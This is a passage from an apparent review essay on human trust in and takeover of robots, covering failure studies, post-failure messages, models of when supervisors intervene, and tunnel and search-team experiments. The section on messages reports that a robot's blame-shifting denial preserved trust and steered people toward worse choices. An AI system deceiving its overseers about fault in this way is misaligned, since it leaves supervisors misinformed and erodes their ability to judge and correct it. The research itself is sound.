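The overall difference between these failures was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05). The order still makes sense, because a robot that throws away a stapler has at least shown that it can pick something up and drop it in the right place. One participant gave this as a reason for believing in its abilities. In the thermos group, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. People might be much less forgiving of a hospital robot that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine.

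Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated robot failures in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. They had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot that placed some of the pieces. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each of the three failures once.

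On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 6.66 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. The next two failures caused no significant further drop. People may still have cared about these failures, because the robot completed a whole puzzle correctly between one failure and the next, which normally meant placing four pieces. In the two-task shelf-picking equation, about four successes offset one failure, so one would expect trust to stay roughly level. Three failures in a row might reduce trust far more.

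People who saw a different failure the second time rated the robot as less intelligent than people who saw the same failure again, perhaps because a new kind of failure suggests that several things are wrong with the robot. They also trusted it slightly less, but the difference was not significant.

The severity of the failure had a clearer effect. People considered misplacing a piece and failing to grip one more serious than freezing, and they trusted the robot less after those failures. Freezing was much more damaging in the betting study, where the robot never finished the job, than in the puzzle study, where it paused and then placed its piece. People seem to mind the work not getting done. Tabatabaei and colleagues also argue that a severe failure is more damaging after a mild one because it comes as more of a shock. The severity of the previous failure affected trust, but the test for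 this combination wasn't significant (p = 0.19).

### Explanations, apologies and denials

In the medicine-delivery experiment, the robot sent a message after every failed delivery. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated how trust changed after each type of message:

| Message | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Short explanation | 0.17 | 0.00 |
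| Long explanation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, presumably because it shifted the blame, for instance to wrong information about the room. Only the long explanation did much to restore low trust. It told people what had gone wrong and that someone was fixing it. But a successful delivery restored low trust with probability 0.21, twice the probability for the best message.

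These differences are uncertain. The 16 participants saw each type of message between 30 and 60 times in total, and the paper gives no standard errors. The robot never stayed silent, so we can't tell whether any message was better than none. Each delivery had a differently named robot, so no robot could keep or break its promise. That probably matters, because Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

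Driving earned participants more points on average, so a convincing denial that preserved their trust encouraged them to keep making the worse choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people about who was at fault.

An apology may also improve people's opinion of a robot without persuading them that it will work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people build a wall of foam bricks with a four-legged robot that fetched materials. Trust was 65 out of 100 at the start, 77 after a success and 57 after a failure. It rose back to 66 after the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Ratings of the robot's warmth rose into the high 70s, but ratings of its competence recovered only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Everyone received the apology, so some of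 this recovery might have happened without it. The weaker recovery in competence ratings matters because a supervisor deciding whether to take over cares mainly about competence.

In the puzzle study, when the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on without comment. They trusted it about as much after a vague admission that something might have gone wrong as after a full explanation followed by a repair. Acknowledging a freeze made no difference to trust, perhaps because there was nothing left to fix.

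### What a takeover does to trust

Supervisors tend to trust a robot less after taking over from it. In the medicine-delivery model, a person with high trust who drives a delivery manually moves to low trust with probability 0.86, and a person with low trust stays there. If driving caused this drop, it would reduce trust more than twice as much as seeing the robot fail and apologise. That would be strange, because people who drive the robot themselves learn nothing new about how well it drives alone. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that choosing to drive manually reflects low trust and then lowers it further.

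Most of the change had probably already happened. In the fitted model, people with high trust never drove easy deliveries and drove only 9% of hard ones, so the 0.86 comes from about 40 cases at most. Someone who has been sending the robot out every time might slowly lose confidence in it without any particular failure causing the loss. The first visible sign would be that they drive a delivery themselves. Because trust never falls after the robot succeeds in the fitted model, the model tends to place the loss of trust just after this first drive, even though it came before.

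Most of the apparent fall in trust can come from what the choice to drive reveals about the person. Suppose that someone is equally likely to have high or low trust, and then chooses to drive a hard delivery. People do this with probability 0.09 at high trust and 0.54 at low trust, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this person has high trust drops from 50% to 14%. Applying the model's 0.86 then lowers it to 2%. The choice alone accounts for the first 36 points of the fall, and only the last 12 depend on driving having any effect on trust.

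The two-task experiment provides better evidence because people rated their trust before and after each takeover. In the equation, which accounts for earlier trust, a takeover lowers trust by less than a failure does, although average ratings were lower after takeovers (6.2) than after failures (6.6). These results can both be true if the people who took over already trusted the arm less.

For someone who starts at 7, the equation still predicts that trust will fall by 0.68 points after a takeover. The takeover itself may cause some of this drop, since a supervisor who believes they have just prevented a crash may count it against the arm as if it had happened. However, supervisors gave their previous rating before the attempt began, so seeing the arm head straight for an obstacle could have both lowered their trust and made them take over. Experimenters could separate these explanations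 by telling people to take over at randomly chosen moments and checking whether their trust still fell.

Takeovers can keep trust low even if they don't reduce it, because a supervisor who is driving can't see the robot succeed. In the medicine-delivery model, a person with low trust sends the robot out about half the time. The robot succeeds on 75% of those deliveries, and each success has a 21% chance of restoring the person's trust. This gives them about an 8% chance of regaining high trust on each delivery, so recovery takes 13 deliveries on average. If they always sent the robot, it would take about 6. The slow recovery didn't lower scores in the hospital, but at the grocery shelf, the extra takeovers would lower a distrustful supervisor's score.

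## What triggers a takeover

A supervisor can stop a robot arm before it moves, when it starts drifting towards an obstacle, or after its third failed grasp. A takeover rate counts these as the same event, but they have different causes. A supervisor who stops the arm before it moves can only be acting on an expectation, while one who intervenes after a third failed grasp is probably reacting to what they have just seen.

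Much of the research on when people take over aims to help robots learn from human corrections. Two models from this work differ on what triggers a takeover. In one, people step in when they think they can do better than the robot is about to do, and in the other, when the robot has stopped making progress on the task.

### Doing better than the robot

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person will probably stop it because they expect it to break the jar. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to bother, since a fall would do little harm. In the model, the probability that the person takes over at a given moment is

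Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c*).

- *s* is the current situation, such as the positions of the arm and the jar.
- *a* is what the person would do if they took over, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of doing it, meaning the total reward that should follow.
- *a*′ is what the robot might do next. The person must decide before seeing this, so E[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] is an average over the actions they think the robot might take.
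- *c* is the effort of stepping in.
- Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.16 at −1.

This comparison model resembles the break-even formula for a supervisor who can also fail. Its gap in value corresponds to the difference between the person's and the robot's chances of success, multiplied by the difference in payoff between success and failure.

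Suppose, using invented figures, that the person thinks they are 50 percentage points more likely than the robot to get past the jar safely. If getting past the jar rather than knocking it off is worth 4 for glass and 1 for plastic, the gaps in value are 2 and 0.5. With an effort of 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.84 for glass and Φ(0.5 − 1) ≈ 0.31 for plastic. The person expects the robot to fail equally often in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the perceived risk does.

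Values like these are hard to measure, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often. A gap of 2 then makes the person about seven times as likely to steer around the jar as to do what the robot is about to do (e² ≈ 7.4). Software can estimate such ratios from a record of what people did at the controls, without knowing the reward they had in mind.

The model treats each moment as a separate decision, so the chance of a takeover grows quickly over time. If the person makes three independent decisions while the robot approaches the plastic jar, that chance rises from 31% to 67%. The model therefore relies heavily on its effort term, *c*, to avoid predicting constant interruptions. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted *c* until takeovers made up less than 30% of the steps. They set it separately for each task, so it is a tuned parameter and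 doesn't measure how much people mind stepping in.

### Simulated and real supervisors

Most of the tests used simulated supervisors that took over according to the model. In most comparisons, a robot trained on these takeovers learned faster than robots trained by other methods. This shows that the training method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it can't show whether they do.

Korkmaz and Bıyık recruited 10 people aged 20 to 28 to supervise a real robot arm. The robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, which it couldn't do at first. Each person watched three attempts to get an idea of the robot's abilities, then supervised more attempts and took over with a game controller whenever they liked.

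People took over about 30–40% of the time, so always guessing "no takeover" would be correct 60–70% of the time. The model predicted takeovers better than this, and better than a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. These results are encouraging, though neither baseline is very hard to beat.

The test is also limited as evidence about timing because, in the model, every step under human control counts as an intervention. A person who is steering at one moment will usually still be steering at the next, so a model could predict much of the record correctly without being good at predicting when people first step in.

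Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people know how the robot tends to behave, which is plausible for someone who has just watched it fail three times. They acknowledge that their model is based only on the current situation, though in practice they also gave it the three previous steps. People may wait to see whether a robot recovers, but the model does not account for this.

### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q-OIL* that people take over mainly in response to what has happened over the last few moments. In their study, eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. Each person supervised one training run per task, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. Participants watched the arm from two camera views and could take over with a device that moved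 its gripper. The arm was learning throughout, partly from their corrections.

The researchers trained an expert policy for each task and estimated the value *V* of the robot's situation at each step. *V* is close to 1 when an expert could finish almost immediately and falls toward 0 as the number of steps an expert would need increases.

The ratio between the values of the robot's current action and the expert's action in the same situation was almost the same at takeovers as at other moments. But progress, the change in *V* over the last few steps, was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

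In the resulting rule, the probability of a takeover at step *t* is

α if *V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise.

The horizon *k* is how many steps back the supervisor looks, and δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158. This horizon is short compared with the average attempt, which lasted about 100 steps.

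The threshold is negative, so a robot triggers the rule only if its value falls far enough. A robot that hovers motionless over a can has a change in value of zero, so the rule doesn't count it as stalled. With the paper's discount of 1% per step, a value of 0.80 means that an expert would need about 22 more steps, and a value of 0.64 means about 44. A fall from 0.80 to 0.64 would fit a robot that has just dropped the can. The fitted rule is therefore better evidence that people react to setbacks than that they react to a robot standing still.

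The researchers compared this rule with one from *RLIF* (2023), a paper on training robots from people's interventions. In the *RLIF* rule, a simulated supervisor almost always steps in if its own action would be better than the robot's by a set margin, and almost never otherwise. The paper acknowledges that real people may not behave this way. The table gives both rules' results on held-out data, with the published precision and recall converted into counts per 1,000 moments, about 84 of which were takeovers.

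| Rule | Moments flagged | Takeovers among them | Takeover rate when flagged | Takeover rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 290 | 51 | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Poor current action | 331 | 38 | 11.4% | 6.9% |

Takeovers were nearly four times as likely at moments the progress rule flagged as at moments it didn't, compared with less than twice as likely for the other rule. But the progress rule missed two takeovers in five, and more than four in five of the moments it flagged were not takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the data they used to choose the horizon and threshold as held out. If they also tested the rule on those data, the results slightly overstate its performance.

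In a second test, researchers checked whether simulated supervisors who follow the progress rule are a good substitute for real ones. Four people supervised robots that learned by six methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. The simulated supervisors produced the same ranking, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The rankings from the current-action rule and from random takeovers matched less closely. The progress rule is therefore useful for testing learning methods, but simulated supervisors could produce the right ranking without stepping in at the right moments.

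### Is it really progress?

Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test their rule against the comparison model. The *RLIF* rule resembles that model, but it uses the robot's actual next action, whereas Korkmaz and Bıyık use the action the person expects. A person who has watched two failed grasps may expect a third even if the robot's next movement is good. The *RLIF* rule's poor performance is therefore only weak evidence against the comparison model.

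The value of a single action also reflects little of what is wrong with a stuck robot, because the researchers calculate it by assuming that an expert will take every later step. A wasted step therefore lowers the value by only about 1%, however many steps the robot has already wasted. A supervisor has to consider whether the robot will ever finish, since no expert will take over unless the supervisor does. If the supervisor compared the robot's chance of finishing with their own, a long stall would look much worse than it does when comparing single actions.

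Reaction time could also produce this pattern. People may respond to a single bad action, such as opening the gripper too early, but need a moment to notice it and reach for the controls. By the time they take over, the value has fallen and the robot's current action may be reasonable. The progress rule would catch this because it looks back 9 steps, but the current-action rule would miss it. A fairer comparison would have both rules look back 9 steps.

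Participants in this study intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the experimenters told them to intervene in these cases, the result partly reflects the instructions.

Supervisors in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gave similar reasons without being shown such a rule. Novices mentioned a robot that had stopped or was failing to progress, and some people gave the robot a set amount of time to recover. Both suggest that the robot's recent history matters.

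*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) provides mixed evidence from a larger set of takeovers. It analysed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people watched a real robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. Sometimes the arm headed for the wrong hole or no hole, and people could grab it and guide it. A neural network predicted these corrections better from seven measures of the arm's motion than from a measure of its path's efficiency alone.

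Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the path so far and not only on the current situation. That is plausible, but both versions of the network received the whole path up to each moment. A network given only the current moment would have been a more direct test.

Their results for progress are also hard to interpret. Removing the arm's distance from its goal improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections, which counts against the idea that people watch for progress towards the goal. But removing a measure of whether the arm was moving straight towards the goal made some predictions worse, and that measure is arguably closer to progress than distance is. The arm also followed smooth, planned paths, so it seldom stalled.

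Most people waited a long time before correcting the arm in this task. Only 6.5% of the data came from corrections made before the arm had covered 70% of its path. The holes were close together, so it may have been hard to tell which one the arm was heading for until it was nearly there.

### How good are the corrections?

The actions that people took in the *Q-OIL* study were often no better than the robot's, although in the comparison model people take over because they have a better action available. Teegavarapu and colleagues calculated how often each participant's action had a higher value than the one the robot would have taken, and the figures ranged from 51.8% to 69.9%.

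The researchers also estimated how many steps an expert would need to finish the task after each action, and divided that by the number needed after the best possible action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for actions in human demonstrations, where people did the task from the start. In 30.1% of the stretches of human control, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took over.

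Some of this may be unfair to the participants. The expert policy had learned only one way of doing each task, so a good action could be classed as a mistake when a participant had another way in mind, such as grasping an object from the other side. Participants also took over in awkward positions they hadn't created, which may be why they did worse than in demonstrations.

Even so, the results count against a strict version of the comparison model. If people took over only when their next action was enough better than the robot's to justify the effort of stepping in, their actions should have beaten the robot's nearly every time. People may overestimate their own driving, or they may not compare single actions. A person who takes over from a stuck robot may have no better next move in mind but believe that they will reach the goal eventually and the robot won't.

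### Expectations that change as the robot struggles

That belief suggests a way to combine the models. Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest that future versions could use Bayes' rule to update the person's expectation of the robot. A stall would then trigger a takeover by making the person expect further failure.

A model of parents shows how failures could trigger a takeover. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models a parent who watches a child struggle with a task and doesn't know the child's chance of success on each try. The parent starts with a belief equivalent to *A* imagined successes and *B* imagined failures, and expects the child to succeed with probability *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). Each failed try adds 1 to *B*. After each failure, the parent compares the reward for taking over with the value of waiting, which includes a penalty for the extra time and the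 chance to take over later.

The same tally can supply the expectation in the comparison model. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a supervisor would succeed 90% of the time, success is worth 4 more than failure, and stepping in carries a penalty of 1. A newcomer starts with a tally of 4 successes and 1 failure, and an experienced supervisor starts with 40 and 10. Both expect the robot to succeed 80% of the time, but they react differently when it keeps failing.

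| Failed grasps so far | Newcomer's expected success | Newcomer's takeover probability | Experienced supervisor's expected success | Experienced supervisor's takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 27% | 80% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 47% | 78% | 30% |
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% | 75% | 34% |

The arm could be in exactly the same position before each grasp, yet the newcomer becomes far more likely to take over. To an observer, the newcomer would seem to follow a progress rule. Unlike the progress rule, the combined model predicts that a short stall should matter less to people who already know the robot well. This assumes that they treat each grasp as a separate try. If they recognise that the arm is repeating the same mistake, they should give up on it sooner.

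Shachnai and colleagues compared their model with the behaviour of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-old children were putting on hockey gear. They divided the job into 11 steps and measured the difficulty of each by how long it took other children. Parents who thought their child was not very good at getting dressed took over more on harder steps. Difficulty made no clear difference among parents who thought their child was highly skilled. Similarly, in the shelf-picking experiment, an obstacle mattered much more to supervisors in the low-trust state.

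This supports the idea that people consider both the difficulty of a task and their opinion of whoever is doing it. It doesn't test whether they update that opinion after each failure, because the analysis records which steps parents took over but not when. Parents also rated their child's skill afterwards, so a frustrating session could have lowered the rating. A parent may also have reasons for stepping in that don't apply to a robot.

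Evidence-accumulation models offer another way to combine the two ideas. In these models, evidence for a decision builds up until it reaches a threshold. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes one by Huang in which evidence builds faster the further the robot is from where it should be. A large error would then trigger a takeover quickly, and a small error would trigger one later if it persisted. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) covers models of this kind for decisions in traffic.

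### Teaching a robot or guarding it

In every robot timing study described so far except the one on operator expertise, people were teaching the robot or thought they were, which might affect when they step in. Someone training a robot can let it fail, reset the scene and try again, and the failure may show them what to correct. But a person supervising a finished robot near a glass jar may have only one chance to keep it from breaking the jar. One would expect a teacher to wait until the robot stalls and a supervisor to step in earlier.

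People who think they are teaching seem to be patient with robots that perform poorly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same shape-sorting task with 60 people, who were told that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The robot learned nothing, and everyone received the full bonus. The robot headed for the right hole in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half.

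| | Poor robot (25% right) | Good robot (75% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left at the correction, for direct motion | 5% | 14% |

People corrected the good robot earlier and more often than necessary, and left more of the poor robot's mistakes uncorrected. The comparison model and the researchers had both predicted the opposite, since people should expect the poor robot to fail and so step in sooner. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and are more forgiving of a poor one.

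Fatigue is another possible explanation. Without correction, the poor robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 trials and the good robot in only 16, and each correction meant physically pushing the arm. People who have already pushed an arm 30 times may leave a few mistakes uncorrected. In the comparison model, fatigue would raise effort, *c*, which might outweigh the lower expectation. Fatigue wouldn't so easily explain the needless corrections of the good robot, unless people with little to do were looking for ways to help.

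The experiment had no group who thought the robot had finished learning, so it can't show whether teaching made people more patient. In the hockey study, parents took over less if a note had told them that dressing helps children learn skills such as problem-solving. But parents think that children learn by trying, while people training a robot believe that it learns from their corrections. Telling people that a robot is learning could therefore make them step in more.

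The earlier experiments suggest that people supervising a robot don't need to see a setback before they take over. In the medicine-delivery experiment, they chose whether to drive before the robot moved, so its progress on that delivery couldn't have influenced them. In the grocery-shelf experiment, the setback that mattered was a crash, and taking over after one would have been too late to save any points. Supervisors still took over fairly often at hard cans. Some may have seen the arm hesitate first, but the published results don't include when each takeover happened.

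### What each model predicts for hard tasks

A task can be hard because the robot is likely to fail, because the person would struggle too, or because a mistake would be costly. These three kinds of difficulty have different effects in the comparison model. Under the progress rule, difficulty matters only if it makes the robot lose progress.

| What makes the task harder | Comparison model | Progress rule |
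|---|---|---|
| The person expects the robot to fail, but it is moving smoothly | More takeovers, perhaps before it starts | No change |
| The robot keeps losing ground | More takeovers if the person expects it to continue | More takeovers |
| The person would do worse, but the robot would not | Fewer takeovers | No change |
| The controls are more tiring to use | Fewer takeovers | No change |
| A failure would do more harm | More takeovers | No change, if value counts only finishing the task |

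Several earlier results agree with the comparison model. People stopped a robot more often when it reached for a wine glass than when it reached for a plastic bottle, and they left more of the work to automation when a task became harder mainly for them. But these experiments measured how often people took over or used automation, not when they stepped in. A person who worries about a wine glass might still wait for the arm to wobble. In that case, both models would be partly right, and the stakes would determine how much wobble the person tolerates.

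Hard tasks could also produce more takeovers without making anyone less patient. In the parents' model, the probability of a takeover is the chance that the child is still failing when the parent's patience runs out. Suppose a supervisor always takes over if a robot hasn't finished after 10 seconds. If the robot has a 5% chance of finishing in each second, the supervisor will take over 60% of the time. If a harder task lowers that chance to 2%, the supervisor will take over 82% of the time.

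The fitted progress rule is unlikely to carry over to longer tasks. With a discount of 1% per step, the value is below 0.158 whenever an expert would need more than about 184 steps to finish, so it can't fall by the 0.158 that the rule requires. The rule therefore wouldn't predict a takeover after even a serious mistake early in a long task, although real supervisors would presumably respond to one. Teegavarapu and colleagues used one threshold for all three of their tasks, but those were short.

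Nobody has yet tested the two models on the same takeovers. A study could show people recordings of an arm approaching a jar, identical except that the jar is glass in some and plastic in others, and ask them to press a button when they would step in. If people pressed earlier for the glass jar, that would count against the progress rule, since the arm's progress would be the same. Adding a pause to some recordings would show whether a stall makes people press sooner. Asking them just before and after the pause how likely the arm is to succeed would show whether their expectations had changed. Telling half the participants that the robot is still learning would show whether teachers and guards step in at different moments.

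## Whether taking over improves the result

A supervisor can be right that a robot is about to fail and still do no better by taking over. A takeover is justified if it was the better choice given what the supervisor knew at the time, and successful if the result is better than what the robot would have achieved alone.

In an invented example, a robot has a 30% chance of getting through a narrow gap and its supervisor has a 50% chance. Taking over is justified, but if the two outcomes are independent, it turns a failure into a success only 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). It turns a success into a failure 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3) and makes no difference the other 50% of the time.

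When a person takes over from a robot, nobody normally sees how the robot would have done alone. In a simulator, researchers can run the robot from the same position with and without the person's help.

### The tunnel-exploration study

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* made this comparison for a robot exploring tunnels. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University recruited 27 staff and PhD students. Each supervised a simulated tracked robot in four unfamiliar tunnel systems, where the aim was to explore as much ground as possible within a time limit. Participants watched the robot's camera feeds and the map it was building. They could intervene once per scenario by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to.

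The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened, at which point the simulation stopped. The researchers later ran it forward from that moment to see how much ground the robot would cover, and compared this with how much a robot covered without help.

In each scenario, the robot got into trouble at a point the researchers had chosen:

- In scenario 1, it gets stuck in a narrow tunnel.
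- In scenario 2, it hesitates at an intersection, makes a U-turn and gets stuck at a dead end.
- In scenario 3, it goes back along a tunnel it has already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one.
- In scenario 4, it struggles on a slope, tries again and gets stuck near an obstacle.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups according to their experience with robots, AI and the simulator.

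| | Novice (11 people) | Intermediate (11) | Experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of takeover | Earliest | Closer to the planned failure | Closer to the planned failure |
| Ground covered, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | More | More, and the most of any group |
| Average confidence in their interventions (1 to 10) | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

In scenarios 1, 2 and 4, the robot was going to get stuck, so novices who stepped in early were right to expect a failure. However, their waypoints often didn't prevent it, and some reduced the ground the robot covered. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, which caused detours, and in scenario 1 they directed it into the narrow tunnel. A supervisor therefore has to recognise when the robot needs help and also know how to get it out.

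It's less clear whether waiting helped. The robot lost time at several points before the planned failure and recovered, so novices may have reacted to delays that it could handle. Intermediates also placed poor waypoints, but they waited longer and did better than novices, which suggests that timing matters. However, they also knew more about robots. The researchers could separate the two effects by running the simulator with experienced participants' waypoints at the moments when novices intervened.

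In scenario 3, the robot did better alone than with human help. Little went wrong until near the end, when it chose the tunnel it had already explored. Only a few people noticed and corrected this, and anyone who had already used their one intervention could not correct it. A supervisor could still have helped with a well-timed waypoint, but the takeovers people made did more harm than good on average.

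The confidence ratings come from only 19 of the 27 participants. Novices were about as confident as experienced participants, although the novices' interventions brought no significant gain. Intermediates outperformed novices but were much less confident. Lee and Moray argued that supervisors decide whether to take over partly by how confident they are in their own ability. If so, some novices will take over when they shouldn't, and some intermediates will miss chances to help.

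The researchers also asked participants whether they would help if the robot asked. All but two said yes, and those two had no preference. Most participants (16 or 17 of the 27, as implied by the published test result) also preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to decide when it needed it. The preference seemed stronger among novices, but expertise made no significant difference. These answers describe what people think they would like, and the study didn't test whether requests would lead to better interventions.

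### Limits of the tunnel results

The experienced group had only five people, so one or two unusually good supervisors could have raised its average considerably. The statistical tests also appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent. They have 96 residual degrees of freedom (a measure of how much independent information is left for estimating random variation), which is what 108 separate observations would give. But each person contributed four interventions, and someone who steps in early in one tunnel will probably do so in the next. A comparison between groups totaling 27 people should have about 24 degrees of freedom, so the published results overstate the evidence that expertise matters.

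The comparison with the robot alone is even weaker. The degrees of freedom imply that the robot ran unassisted only once per scenario, or four times in total. With so few runs, novices could easily have made the result better or worse without the difference reaching significance (p = 0.13).

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The overall test for differences in ground covered gives p = 0.036, but the paper reports p-values below 0.001 for comparisons between pairs of groups, which is stronger evidence than such an overall result allows. The ranking of the groups is plausible, but the size and certainty of the differences are in doubt.

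The four scenarios pose different kinds of difficulty, so they don't form a scale from easy to hard. A steep slope is hard to climb, while an intersection requires a choice of route. The study therefore can't show that takeovers become more useful as tasks become more complex. However, the results suggest that people are better at helping a robot that is visibly stuck than one that is moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

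### Search teams with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with real robots. Of its 16 search-and-rescue missions, four were earlier cave runs with an operator and no autonomous counterpart, so the comparison uses the other 12, which formed six pairs. In each of these 30-minute missions, three or four ground robots searched an outdoor course for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor.

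Two expert operators took part. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them. In the second, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed the objects they detected. The table shows how many objects each team found.

| Pair of missions | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
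| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

(The paper gives the second total as 81, apparently because it includes two objects from mission 8 that the team classified after time ran out.)

Seven of the 11 extra objects come from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle had created a narrow gap. The operator got the robots through it, but on their own they couldn't make much progress beyond it. When the second operator used the same course in missions 7 and 8, the two teams tied. The operators made a large difference in one pair of missions, a modest one in another, and little or none in the other four. A typical mission might gain almost nothing from a supervisor, but the average benefit can still be worthwhile if robots occasionally get stuck.

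When the operators had control, the robots covered about 11% more ground and had two safety incidents instead of three, a difference too small to mean much. The operators found these missions more demanding. They also took about 35 seconds longer to review the robots' detections and 70 seconds longer to report them. Part of that delay may be due to the order of the missions, since the operators always had control first and knew the course better the second time.

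These results measure the value of having an operator, rather than the value of taking over alone. The operators drove by joystick for only about two minutes per mission on average. They spent much more time giving general directions, such as which areas to explore first, while the robots drove themselves.

In interviews, the operators doubted that all their interventions had been necessary. One described giving the robots "a couple of hints where to go" that they may not have needed. According to another comment, operators on an earlier cave run took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, and they caused the robots to roll over, damaging the hardware. One operator admitted wanting to intervene more after robot troubles had put them in a bad mood.

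After watching the autonomous missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. Even experts with experience of about 100 missions had underestimated what the robots could do alone. Robinson and colleagues report that one operator suggested having new operators watch autonomous runs as part of their training. This would show them what the robots can do alone, which supervisors don't see when they keep taking over. New operators would also need to see runs like mission 6, where the robots needed help.

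### Switching between manual and autonomous control

People can take over effectively if they know when they are likely to do better than the robot. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people guided a simulated robot through a maze and back. Each person did this in three ways: with a joystick, by clicking on destinations that the robot drove to by itself, and by switching between the two whenever they liked.

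In one part of the maze, the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomous navigation worse. In another, participants had to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same three-dimensional object, which distracted them from driving. The overall score in the table is completion time plus 10 seconds per collision, so lower is better.

| | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Free switching |
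|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 430 | 484 | 414 |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overall score | 454 | 490 | 419 |
| Perceived workload | 48 | 35 | 41 |

People scored significantly better overall when they could switch freely between manual and autonomous driving than when they had only one mode. They were slightly faster than with the joystick alone and avoided most of the collisions, which mainly happened when people tried to drive and compare pictures at once. Much of the benefit over manual driving therefore probably came from handing control to the robot at the right time, rather than from taking it back.

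This experiment made good decisions easier than the tunnel study did. Before starting, participants had to complete three practice runs without a collision. These runs included the same two kinds of problem as the experiment, so participants had seen where autonomous driving struggled and where they struggled themselves. They could also reverse a bad decision by pressing a button, whereas a supervisor in the tunnels could intervene only once. The results show that trained people can switch well in these conditions, but not that they would do so when a robot fails in an unfamiliar way.

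Either the operator or the robot can decide when to switch control between them. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated office. Participants either drove the robot or monitored it remotely, and had a second task throughout. The work was more efficient and less demanding when the robot controlled the switching than when participants did, but they had poorer situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what was happening around the robot and what was likely to happen next.

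An operator with better awareness may be more useful when something unusual goes wrong, so a small loss of efficiency could be worth accepting. But awareness doesn't improve the result if the operator never needs it. Environmental complexity, one of the study's themes, could affect this balance, since unexpected problems are presumably more common in complicated surroundings. However, the trade-off that Arie and colleagues report is between two ways of switching, and it doesn't show whether human takeovers help more in such surroundings.

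### Preferring control that performs worse

People sometimes prefer to control a robot themselves even when this gives worse results. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, had people use a robot arm to spear bites of food with a fork. They analysed data from 22 people, who had tried four methods:

- With direct control, the person positioned the fork by joystick.
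- With late assistance, the robot helped once its software was fairly sure which bite the person wanted.
- With continuous assistance, the robot helped from the start by making movements that were useful for reaching any of the bites.
- With full autonomy, the robot chose a bite and positioned the fork by itself.

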